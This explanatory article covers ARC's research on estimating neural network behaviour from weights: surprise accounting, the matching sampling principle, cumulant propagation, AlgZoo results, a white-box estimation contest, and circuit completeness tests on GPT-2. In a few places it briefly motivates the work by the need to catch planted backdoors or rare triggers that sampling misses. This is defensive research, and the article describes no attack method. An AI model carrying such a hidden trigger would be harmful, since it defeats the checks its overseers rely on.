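The program took about three seconds and returned 0.99992. The true value, measured by sampling, was 0.99990. For networks that pick the largest of ten numbers, the cubic proof had established an average accuracy of only 91.4%. The program's estimate is clearly much closer to the truth, although the comparison is rough because Gross and colleagues bounded the share of correct answers, allowed repeated numbers and averaged over many networks.

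It isn't hard to estimate the accuracy of a nearly perfect network closely, so Wu also made 100 worse versions by adding random noise to every weight. The estimates for these versions were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and using more bins consistently lowered them. Wu was fairly satisfied with this result, and the program had few settings that anyone could have adjusted to make the result look better. But the estimates usually exceeded the true accuracy, which a lower bound from a valid proof can never do. Someone who relied on them to show that a network meets a minimum accuracy would sometimes approve one that doesn't.

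### The search for general rules

Wu wrote this program for one design of network. ARC's larger aim was a general heuristic estimator, which would be to heuristic arguments what a proof checker is to proofs. The estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess based on them. ARC's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an argument shows that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the guess should rise to 90.5.

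Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a sensible estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. Its estimate of a known constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. If there is a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimator should not give a negative estimate once it has that proof. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or reordering relevant ones. When no argument connects two quantities, it should estimate their product by multiplying its estimates of each.

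The simplest candidate treats every gate in a logical circuit as independent. On a small circuit with three inputs, it estimates the chance of a TRUE output as 30/64, or about 47%. The correct figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. A more refined candidate tracks selected correlations, but its probability estimates are often below 0 or above 1.

A valid argument can sometimes make even a perfect estimator less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the true sum. Christiano and colleagues add that people who look for misleading arguments will usually find some. This matters for an inspection if the people who supply the arguments have an interest in the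 result.

In a 2024 follow-up, ARC tried to add a rule that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If you already expect new evidence to raise your estimate, you should raise it now. One version required the estimator to correctly answer questions about its own future estimates, but a programmer could satisfy this by having it treat such questions as a special case. Another version required the errors to average out over a class of problems. For one simple class, the natural way to combine two estimates under this requirement would involve solving 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known polynomial-time method. In another case, the combined estimate could be negative for a quantity that can't be negative.

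ARC rejected the second version too and left the question open. Two of the original properties, those about adding estimates and respecting proofs, had held up, but some estimators have both and still give unreasonable answers. The work didn't produce the estimator, but it stated the problem much more clearly and gave reasons why several obvious solutions fail.

### Surprise accounting and a circuit that is always TRUE

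Rules of this kind would settle which arguments are valid, but not whether people have found enough of them. ARC addresses this by scoring explanations in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is worth 1 bit and ten heads in a row are worth 10. The score has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

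Surprise accounting measures two things. The first is how often something in the explanation fits for no apparent reason, and the second is how unlikely the behaviour still seems given the explanation. These correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so you can add them and compare the totals for different explanations.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves both receive the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those into a single value. A final gate combines the values from the two halves. Every gate is either AND, which outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, or OR, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. Some wires carry a NOT, which reverses the value. The circuit looks random, but it outputs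 TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation includes | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs was as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so finding them all TRUE counts as 256 bits of surprise.

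The final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this adds 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The 256 outputs add 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

Next, compare each wire that enters a gate in the top half with the corresponding wire in the bottom half. On the eight pairs of wires that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT. On the seven later pairs, including the pair that enters the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. These are 15 coincidences, and they cost 15 bits. They imply that corresponding wires tend to carry opposite values. On the first layer the values are always opposite, which is a correlation of −1. The correlation halves at each layer of gates, because the explanation still treats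 the choice of AND or OR as random. Roughly speaking, two corresponding gates of different types preserve the opposition, and two of the same type destroy it. The inputs to the final gate therefore have a correlation of −0.125. This makes it slightly less likely that both are FALSE, and the chance of a TRUE output rises to

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125

The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17. The discovery costs 15 bits and saves 15.08.

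Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds another 7 bits. By a standard rule of logic, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Swapping ANDs and ORs and negating the inputs therefore makes the bottom half output the opposite of the top half. One of them is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

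The last explanation is a proof, while the earlier ones are estimates. ARC doesn't expect the best explanation to always be a proof. For a hash function, it expects no explanation to be better than treating the output as random. The circuit example also shows how hard an automatic search for explanations might be. The pattern of NOTs is essential to the answer, but by itself it improves the score by less than a tenth of a bit, so a search that kept only clear improvements would have discarded it.

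### When to stop looking

Even if an explanation has a low score, another may have a lower one. ARC therefore compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. If the two match, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation. The structure behind the behaviour must come from optimization, so an explanation that accounts for all of that optimization leaves nothing for an undiscovered pattern to explain. Of the methods so far, this comes closest to a test of completeness, because it compares what people have found with a total they can, in principle, calculate separately.

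ARC knows that total for the circuit because it built the circuit. It chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its exact opposite, and joined the two with an OR. This fixed 23 binary choices: 15 for the NOTs, 7 for the gates and 1 for the final OR. The explanation also takes 23 bits, so there is nothing left to find, unless some further pattern arose by accident.

The answer depends on the circuit's history, however. For the output to always be TRUE, the bottom half only has to be TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE, so the halves needn't be exact opposites. With one input and no gates, the chance that two random halves meet this condition is 1/2. Each layer of gates changes a chance q to (q² + 2q)/4, which gives about 0.31, 0.18 and 0.098 after one, two and three layers. The final gate also has to be an OR, so about 5% of all random circuits of this shape always output TRUE. Someone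 who generated random circuits until one worked would need about 20 attempts, which is just over 4 bits of selection. They might end up with the same circuit. By ARC's rule, the 23-bit explanation would then have about 19 bits too many, and there should be a better one. An inspector therefore has to know how a system was made to apply the rule.

Like a proof, the rule covers only the behaviour that somebody chose to explain, so an explanation of a network's low average error can be complete without mentioning a mechanism that has no effect on the average. ARC checked the circuit on every input, which is impossible for a large network. For large networks, ARC proposes using sampling to establish that a failure is rare, finding the best explanation for that, and then working out what the explanation implies about untested inputs. Somebody who had seen the circuit output TRUE on 99% of inputs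 would probably find the same 23-bit explanation, and would then know that it outputs TRUE on all of them. For rarer failures, ARC has suggested adjusting a general explanation of the network to focus on the unusual inputs that matter.

### The choice of reference class

Critics have asked why noticing that the final gate is an OR should count as exactly 1 bit, since specifying which of the 15 gates is meant takes almost 4 more. ARC replied that its bit counts assume a reference class, an imagined population of circuits from which this one might have come. In that population, each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and each wire into a gate has an even chance of carrying a NOT.

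The number of bits depends on the choice of population. If gates could also be XOR, which outputs TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, each of the eight facts about gate types would take log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, instead of 1. The full explanation would then require about 27.7 bits, although the circuit would be the same. ARC has conceded that its choice was somewhat arbitrary and that this is an unresolved obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. It would even like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact population.

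This objection affects the stopping rule less than the score. ARC's construction would also have fixed 27.7 bits' worth of choices in the larger population, so the two figures would still match. But the comparison works only if people measure both figures against the same population. They can do this for a circuit they built themselves, but for a trained network they would have to decide what else training might have produced.

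ARC says that surprise accounting shares a basic idea with minimum description length, an established method that picks the model with the shortest combined description of the model and the data, and that it strongly resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a related formula. Surprise accounting differs from minimum description length because it explains an existing model instead of choosing one. Given the circuit's 256 outputs, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the data perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves as it does.

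### Measuring the optimization in a trained network

For a trained network, the total that an explanation has to match is the amount of selection that training carried out. The most direct measure would be the probability that random weights perform equally well. If one random setting in 2⁴⁰ does, training supplied about 40 bits of selection. Checking this would mean testing about a trillion random networks, which may be possible for tiny networks but not for large ones.

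The storage space of the weights is an upper limit, since training can't select more precisely than the weights can record. The real figure may be far lower. Wu suggests reducing the limit when a network's behaviour doesn't depend on the exact values of its weights. Wu didn't do the full accounting for the network that picks the largest number, but strongly suspected that the explanation exceeded the limit. If so, the most accurate estimate described so far would fail ARC's own test of a complete explanation.

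ARC has since applied surprise accounting to other trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, that perform simple tasks on lists of numbers. ARC's standard for fully understanding one of these networks is to estimate its performance with no more bits of total surprise than training used to select it.

The smallest network it analysed in detail has 10 weights. It reads two numbers and reports the position of the second largest, which is simply the smaller one, and it makes about one mistake in 13,000. Its decision depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers, and the weighting changes between regions of possible inputs. ARC added up the cost of the explanation as follows:

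- The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of 4 of them was larger or smaller than 1, cost 14 bits.
- In four regions, one of the two input numbers had to count for more than the other, which cost 4 bits.
- In two further regions, the two numbers had to count almost equally, to within about one part in 2¹¹. This cost 11 bits for each region, or 22 in all.

The total is about 40 bits. Almost no surprise remains after that, because the explanation predicts the error rate nearly exactly. ARC also used the explanation to write a network by hand that makes no mistakes.

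However, ARC did not measure how many bits training had used. It judged 40 plausible because the network could hardly have become so accurate unless training had made the two numbers count almost equally in those regions. At 32 bits per weight, the upper limit is 320 bits, which is too high to confirm or rule out 40. ARC said it could be "relatively comfortable" claiming a full understanding.

A second network, with 32 weights, finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC thinks it more or less understands this one, but says the case is less clear. A third, with 432 weights, does the same for ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of its 16 neurons compute, but most of the others have too many connections to separate in this way, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the accuracy. Checking every region, as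 ARC did for the smallest network, would not help, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the calculation gets longer. The surprise of the explanation would soon exceed even the upper limit set by the weights, so surprise accounting does at least reject an explanation that is only an exhaustive check.

The required precision would be a serious problem in a large network. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each can contain at most 1.6 trillion bits of optimization. Even if researchers could measure the optimization to within one part in a thousand, they could be off by up to 1.6 billion bits. A mechanism that took a few thousand bits to select could easily go unnoticed.

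A plain count of bits may not be the right measure either. The researcher at ARC points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned without any human examples, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a starting value for the random numbers could in principle reproduce the whole network. But using that description means repeating the training. The researcher suggests that a useful explanation might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The researcher also calls many of these ideas "half-baked" and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying and using structure.

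ARC originally planned to find explanations automatically, by starting with a general explanation that has many adjustable settings and tuning them to minimize total surprise while the network trained. Building the explanation during training would help to account for how the network came about, including any backdoor somebody had planted. ARC has not published a demonstration of this on a trained network.

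ARC has increasingly turned to the easier goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Its articles since *AlgZoo* are mainly about this kind of estimation.

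## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights instead of by sampling

Until 2025, ARC had no fixed standard for deciding whether a heuristic estimate was good enough. It then settled on matching random sampling, a standard anybody can check. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out this standard and describes the first problems on which ARC tried to meet it.

### Multiplying three rare events

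Suppose a program checks a network's outputs and raises an alarm only if an output meets three conditions. If each condition holds for one random input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. A tester who knew nothing about the conditions would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one alarm. A tester who knew about them could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which ARC says would take roughly three million runs.

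Three million runs is a bare minimum. A one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs, and if any condition never occurs, the estimated product is zero. With 100 million runs per condition, each would occur about 100 times, and the estimated product would typically be within about 17% of the true value. That takes 300 million runs in total, still about three billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

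The method needs fewer runs because its explanation of the network treats the three conditions as independent. If that explanation is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, if one input in a billion contained a trigger that met all three conditions at once, alarms would be a billion times more common than estimated, and three million runs would almost certainly not include the trigger.

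### The matching sampling principle

Let M be a network with weights θ, and let x be a random input. The goal is to estimate the average output, E[M(x)]. Averaging N runs gives an expected squared error of Var[M(x)]/N, where Var[M(x)] measures how much the output varies across inputs. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a tolerance of ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that every network design has an estimator, G, that can do as well as this. For any weights θ there should be an explanation π, at most about as long as the weights themselves, with which G achieves

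(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

for every ε, in roughly the time that 1/ε² runs would take. G must also be mechanistic, a requirement that rules out sampling.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, c, which works like a question about its behaviour. One explanation has to serve for every value of c, and it is too short to list all the answers. G then has to do as well as sampling on average over random questions:

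E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x[M(c, x)] ]

The explanation is meant for a program to use. ARC expects it to be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, so even a complete explanation would not give an inspector a list of mechanisms to read.

To show why the principle might be true, ARC describes a circuit with 100 binary inputs. A rough argument gives a 50% chance that it outputs TRUE, but the real figure is 49%, a difference that ten thousand samples would be enough to reveal. With so many possible inputs, a gap of one percentage point is too large to be an accident, so there should be an explanation for it. The explanation may be that some gates share an input, so treating them as independent gives the wrong answer.

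Alternatively, only ten of the 100 inputs might matter, and the circuit might happen to output TRUE for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to name the ten inputs, and the estimator can check the combinations one by one. If it has time to check just 512, its estimate will be only slightly better than a sampler's. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

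### Losing to sampling as a sign of an incomplete explanation

If the principle is true, a good estimator with a full explanation can't do worse than sampling. ARC concludes that when an estimator does worse, its explanation must have left out some of the network's structure. This would let researchers detect an omission just by comparing the error rates of the two methods, without knowing what was left out.

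An estimator can match the accuracy of sampling even if its explanation of the network is incomplete. Suppose a network outputs TRUE about half the time, and an undiscovered mechanism raises that share by one in a million. The typical error from sampling is larger than this until the sample reaches about 250 billion runs. Against a smaller sample, an estimator could ignore the mechanism and still be as accurate.

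The inequality has to hold for every ε, so in principle the omission would eventually show up, but an experiment can test only the values of ε that are feasible to test. A mechanism that has no effect on the measured average would never show up, and a proof about accuracy has the same limit.

### What counts as mechanistic

The principle would be trivial if G didn't have to be mechanistic, because G could simply sample, which always matches sampling and needs no explanation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule, as stated in June 2026, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated in 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general.

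Suppose an explanation of a network with 20 binary inputs implies only that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs and still assume an average of 0 for the rest, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator must give an answer that looks absurd until somebody supplies that explanation.

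A mechanistic estimator may use random numbers to choose which inputs to examine. ARC's example is estimating the average of the Liouville function, λ(i), over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰. To find λ(i), split i into primes and count them, including repeats. An even count gives +1, and an odd count gives −1. A sampler would pick m numbers at random, add up their values and divide by m. ARC's estimator may add up the same m values, but it divides by 2³⁰ because it counts the value of every unexamined number as 0. This is based on the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the value at one number gives no information about the value at another.

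This estimator could be badly wrong if either presumption were false. When ARC published the example, mathematicians had proved only the first. ARC noted that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how primes are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the first N values of λ grows hardly any faster than √N, much as a sum of N coin flips would. That fits the estimator's starting guess of 0 for large N, but it does not make the values independent, since λ(2i) always equals −λ(i) because doubling a number adds one prime factor.

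### Cumulant propagation in two variables

ARC's main mechanistic estimator is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distributions of the values in each layer in turn, without running the network on any particular input.

Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. (A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. For two quantities X and Y, the definition gives

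E[XY] = κ(X) κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

where κ(X) and κ(Y) are the averages and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. The presumption of independence amounts to setting the last term to zero. Cumulant propagation keeps all the terms up to some chosen order, K, and sets the rest to zero.

Here is an invented network with two inputs, small enough to work out by hand:

1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard bell curve. Their averages are 0, their variances are 1 and their covariance is 0.
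2. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. They share x₁, so their covariance is 0.6. No approximation is necessary for this step, because it only multiplies and adds.
3. The network replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU operation). Each result now has an average of 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The new covariance is the sum of a series that begins 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.0796 × 0.6², and it comes to about 0.180.
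4. The next layer subtracts the second result from the first. The difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322.
5. A final ReLU replaces negative differences with zero. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be √0.322 × 0.399, or about 0.23.

The true average is 0.18. The estimate depends on how many cumulants the calculation keeps:

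| Cumulants kept | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Averages and variances | 0.33 |
| Also the covariance | 0.23 |
| Also the fourth cumulant of the difference | 0.21 |
| True value | 0.18 |

The remaining error comes from the distribution of the difference, which is far from a bell curve. The difference is exactly zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35% of the time. In a wide network, each number in a layer is the sum of hundreds of small contributions, and such sums are usually much closer to a bell curve, so the method works better as networks get wider.

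*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a practical algorithm for multilayer networks (MLPs) with random weights. The squared error of the basic version falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The covariance between two different neurons is typically small, so a short series approximates it well, but a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself) stays large however wide the network is. The algorithm therefore handles terms that repeat a neuron separately and more precisely. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

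### Results on random half-spaces and random networks

The first problem ARC solved under its new standard concerns half-spaces. Given k randomly chosen directions in n-dimensional space, the task is to estimate the chance that a random vector x lies within 90 degrees of all of them. This is also the chance that a single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights outputs only zeros.

ARC's method adds the directions one at a time. After each step, it replaces the exact condition with the closest polynomial of low degree, and at the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. ARC reports that this competes with sampling in theory and in practice. The same approach can estimate the chance that a random logical formula is true, and the permanent (a quantity similar to the determinant) of a random matrix of +1s and −1s. ARC has no general solution when the directions come from a less symmetrical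 distribution or from training.

For random networks, Wu and colleagues proved a stronger result. To reach a squared error of about ε² on a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². At a given depth, their algorithm is therefore faster than sampling once the network is wide enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be worse.

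They then tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. The best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, they became less efficient than sampling once they kept fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges.

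The results for rare events matter more for a completeness guarantee. Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* that a failure too rare for sampling to detect can become much more likely when the inputs change. Wu and colleagues modified their four-layer networks to output whether a final value exceeded a high threshold, and estimated how often this would happen. They compared the algorithm with a sampler given about as much computation. This allowed 5,695 runs, which are almost useless for estimating events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer, at roughly 1 in 570,000.

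These estimates didn't rely on any explanation, because random weights contain no structure from training. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the estimate after each step of training.

### Sampling still wins on deep networks

The base case is itself incomplete, because cumulant propagation becomes less accurate in deeper networks, as each layer introduces a small error that later layers carry forward. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to find better methods. Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that it "strongly"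 expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

The contest results so far have not supported this. The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give cumulant-based methods a better chance. Phase 2 closed to entries in October 2026.

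*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the published Phase 1 entries, explains what went wrong. One team found that ARC's third-order method was 46 times as efficient as sampling at four layers, but only 1.3 times as efficient at 32 layers, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. The leading published entries ran the networks on evenly spaced inputs instead of purely random ones, and used the weights to skip neurons that would never become active.

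One team improved on cumulant propagation by carrying forward a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. On 30 test networks, its error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times the error obtained with evenly spaced inputs. The team also analysed the first part of the network mathematically and used the result to correct a sampler, which reduced the sampler's error by about 18%. These are only the methods that people chose to describe. One participant counted 864 graded submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

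The Phase 1 results also complicate the test for incomplete explanations. A random network has no learned structure for an explanation to omit, so when an estimator does worse than sampling at 32 layers, the problem must be the estimator. Doing worse than sampling therefore indicates a missing mechanism only if researchers already have an estimator that would match sampling when given a complete explanation. Nobody has yet demonstrated such an estimator for deep networks, even random ones. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the same question for narrow networks.

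### Networks shaped by training

Training makes the problem harder because the higher-order cumulants that the algorithm discards can become very important. In its first attempt at a trained network, ARC kept most of the weights random. The network had one very wide hidden layer, and training adjusted only the second set of weights, which combine the hidden neurons into a single output.

For this network, ARC approximates the output by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation π lists the polynomial's coefficients, and the estimator uses them to calculate the cumulants of the output. ARC found that if the hidden layer is wide enough, the explanation has room for all the coefficients the estimator needs. It also believed that a program could learn them while the network trains. But each cumulant is an infinite sum of combinations of these coefficients. By November 2025, ARC could approximate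 the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but had only a partial solution for less extreme cases.

ARC's AlgZoo collection shows how hard fully trained networks are to analyse, even tiny ones. It includes recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. In the network with 10 weights, the line that separates the two answers is tilted very slightly away from the correct line. ARC used the size of the tilt to calculate an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of arithmetic operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. For the network with 32 weights, ARC exploited approximate symmetries and did about as well as sampling.

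ARC could not match sampling on the network with 432 weights, which finds the second largest of ten numbers, but it discovered part of the network's method. Two of the 16 neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. Three others are involved in finding the largest number when one position is left out. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the largest remaining number is the second largest overall. ARC then used this principle to design its own network with 22 neurons, which is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one.

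So ARC understood one good way to do the task, but it could not match most of the trained network's other neurons to parts of its own design. It also could not explain how its approximations add up. ARC has posed this network as an open challenge, and says that matching sampling on it, or on most of the collection's larger networks, would be a major breakthrough. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding a language model will probably require understanding networks like these first.

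### Finding an explanation and trusting it

The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good explanation exists. Even if it is true, researchers may have no practical way to find the explanation for a particular network. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain", in which every training algorithm T has a matching algorithm E that builds the explanation. Both start from the same random seed s, so T(s) is the trained network and E(s) is its explanation. E has access to every step of training, which ARC sees as its best answer to deliberately hidden structure. E may take only about as long as T, in which case producing a network and its explanation would take about twice as much computing time as training alone. ARC would consider that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

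This version requires the estimates to be accurate on average across random seeds as well as questions. That requirement could be met even if the estimates were badly wrong for a small share of training runs, and a developer who had trained a single network would not know whether that run was one of them.

The estimator also doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An algorithm that tracked this search could report that the network is unusual but could not prove it concisely, so the estimator would have to accept the report without checking it. Checking such claims could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. A guarantee based on "train and explain" would therefore have to assume that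 E worked correctly. In a compact proof, by contrast, a mistaken explanation can only weaken the bound.

An explanation might take the form of a compressed version of the network. If training has given the weights some structure, a shorter program might reconstruct them quickly, and the estimator could treat whatever the program doesn't capture as random. ARC has since said that this idea doesn't quite work as first stated. In June 2026, ARC still lacked a fully understood example of finding structure and giving it to an estimator, and said that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

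ARC's broadest conjecture is that mechanistic estimation can match any other estimation method, given a record of how the weights came about. Wu and colleagues point out that this would let someone estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist, but he puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

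## The case for testing whether a circuit is complete

Researchers who study circuits test completeness by experiment. They damage the network in various ways and check whether the circuit alone reacts the same way. If the circuit is complete, removing one of its components should affect the circuit and the full network equally. A difference means that something is missing, even if nobody knows what. These tests work on ordinary trained language models, which neither compact proofs nor mechanistic estimators can yet handle. But passing them shows only that the circuit matches the network under the interventions researchers tried.

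### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard tests along with a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers measured success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

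Working backwards from the output, they found 26 heads that do most of the work, in three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Induction heads, which complete "Dursley" in the earlier example, also help signal where the repeated name first occurred. Two negative name movers make the model less likely to choose the right name, perhaps to keep it from being too confident. Eight backup name movers take over most of the copying when the three main name movers are missing.

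To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over similar prompts that contain three unrelated names. This mean ablation preserves information about grammar but deletes information about which name occurs twice. They did not ablate the MLP layers, so the circuit could be complete only as a list of attention heads. But the model can no longer do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

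### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full network, C the circuit and K a set of components. C \ K is the circuit with K removed, and F is the average logit difference that remains. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

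A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole network when both are intact, and complete if it also does so when the same components are removed from both. A third criterion, minimality, stops researchers from meeting the first two by listing the whole network as the circuit.

The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. In the completeness tests, the circuit and the model stayed close when the researchers removed random subsets or a whole class of heads at a time. But they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, when they searched for damaging subsets, so the circuit was incomplete by their own standard.

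A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, so on faithfulness alone it looked better than the larger circuit. But when the name movers were removed from both, the simpler circuit could no longer copy the name, while the full model still could, using its backup name movers.

### What a search through subsets can miss

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Testing each on 100 prompts, in both the circuit and the full model, would take about 13 billion runs. A large computing cluster might manage this for a model as small as GPT-2, but each extra head doubles the number of subsets, so a circuit of 100 components has about 10³⁰.

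Wang and colleagues therefore tried ten random subsets. If all ten passed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of all subsets fail, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The completeness criterion requires that none fail. Removing a random subset also takes out about half the circuit, which can disable both the circuit and the model and hide the difference between them.

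Their greedy search did better. At each step, it drew ten random heads from those left in the circuit and removed the one that widened the gap most. Such a search can still miss a pair of heads that matters only when both are gone, because removing either one alone appears to do nothing. The damaging sets it found were also hard to interpret. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a head that tracks the previous token. The researchers knew that their circuit was missing something, but they could not tell from these sets what it was.

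### Backup components

Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that form an OR gate, so either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, because A produces the answer by itself. To expose the omission of B, a tester has to remove A from both the circuit and the network. The circuit then can't produce the answer, but the network still does through B.

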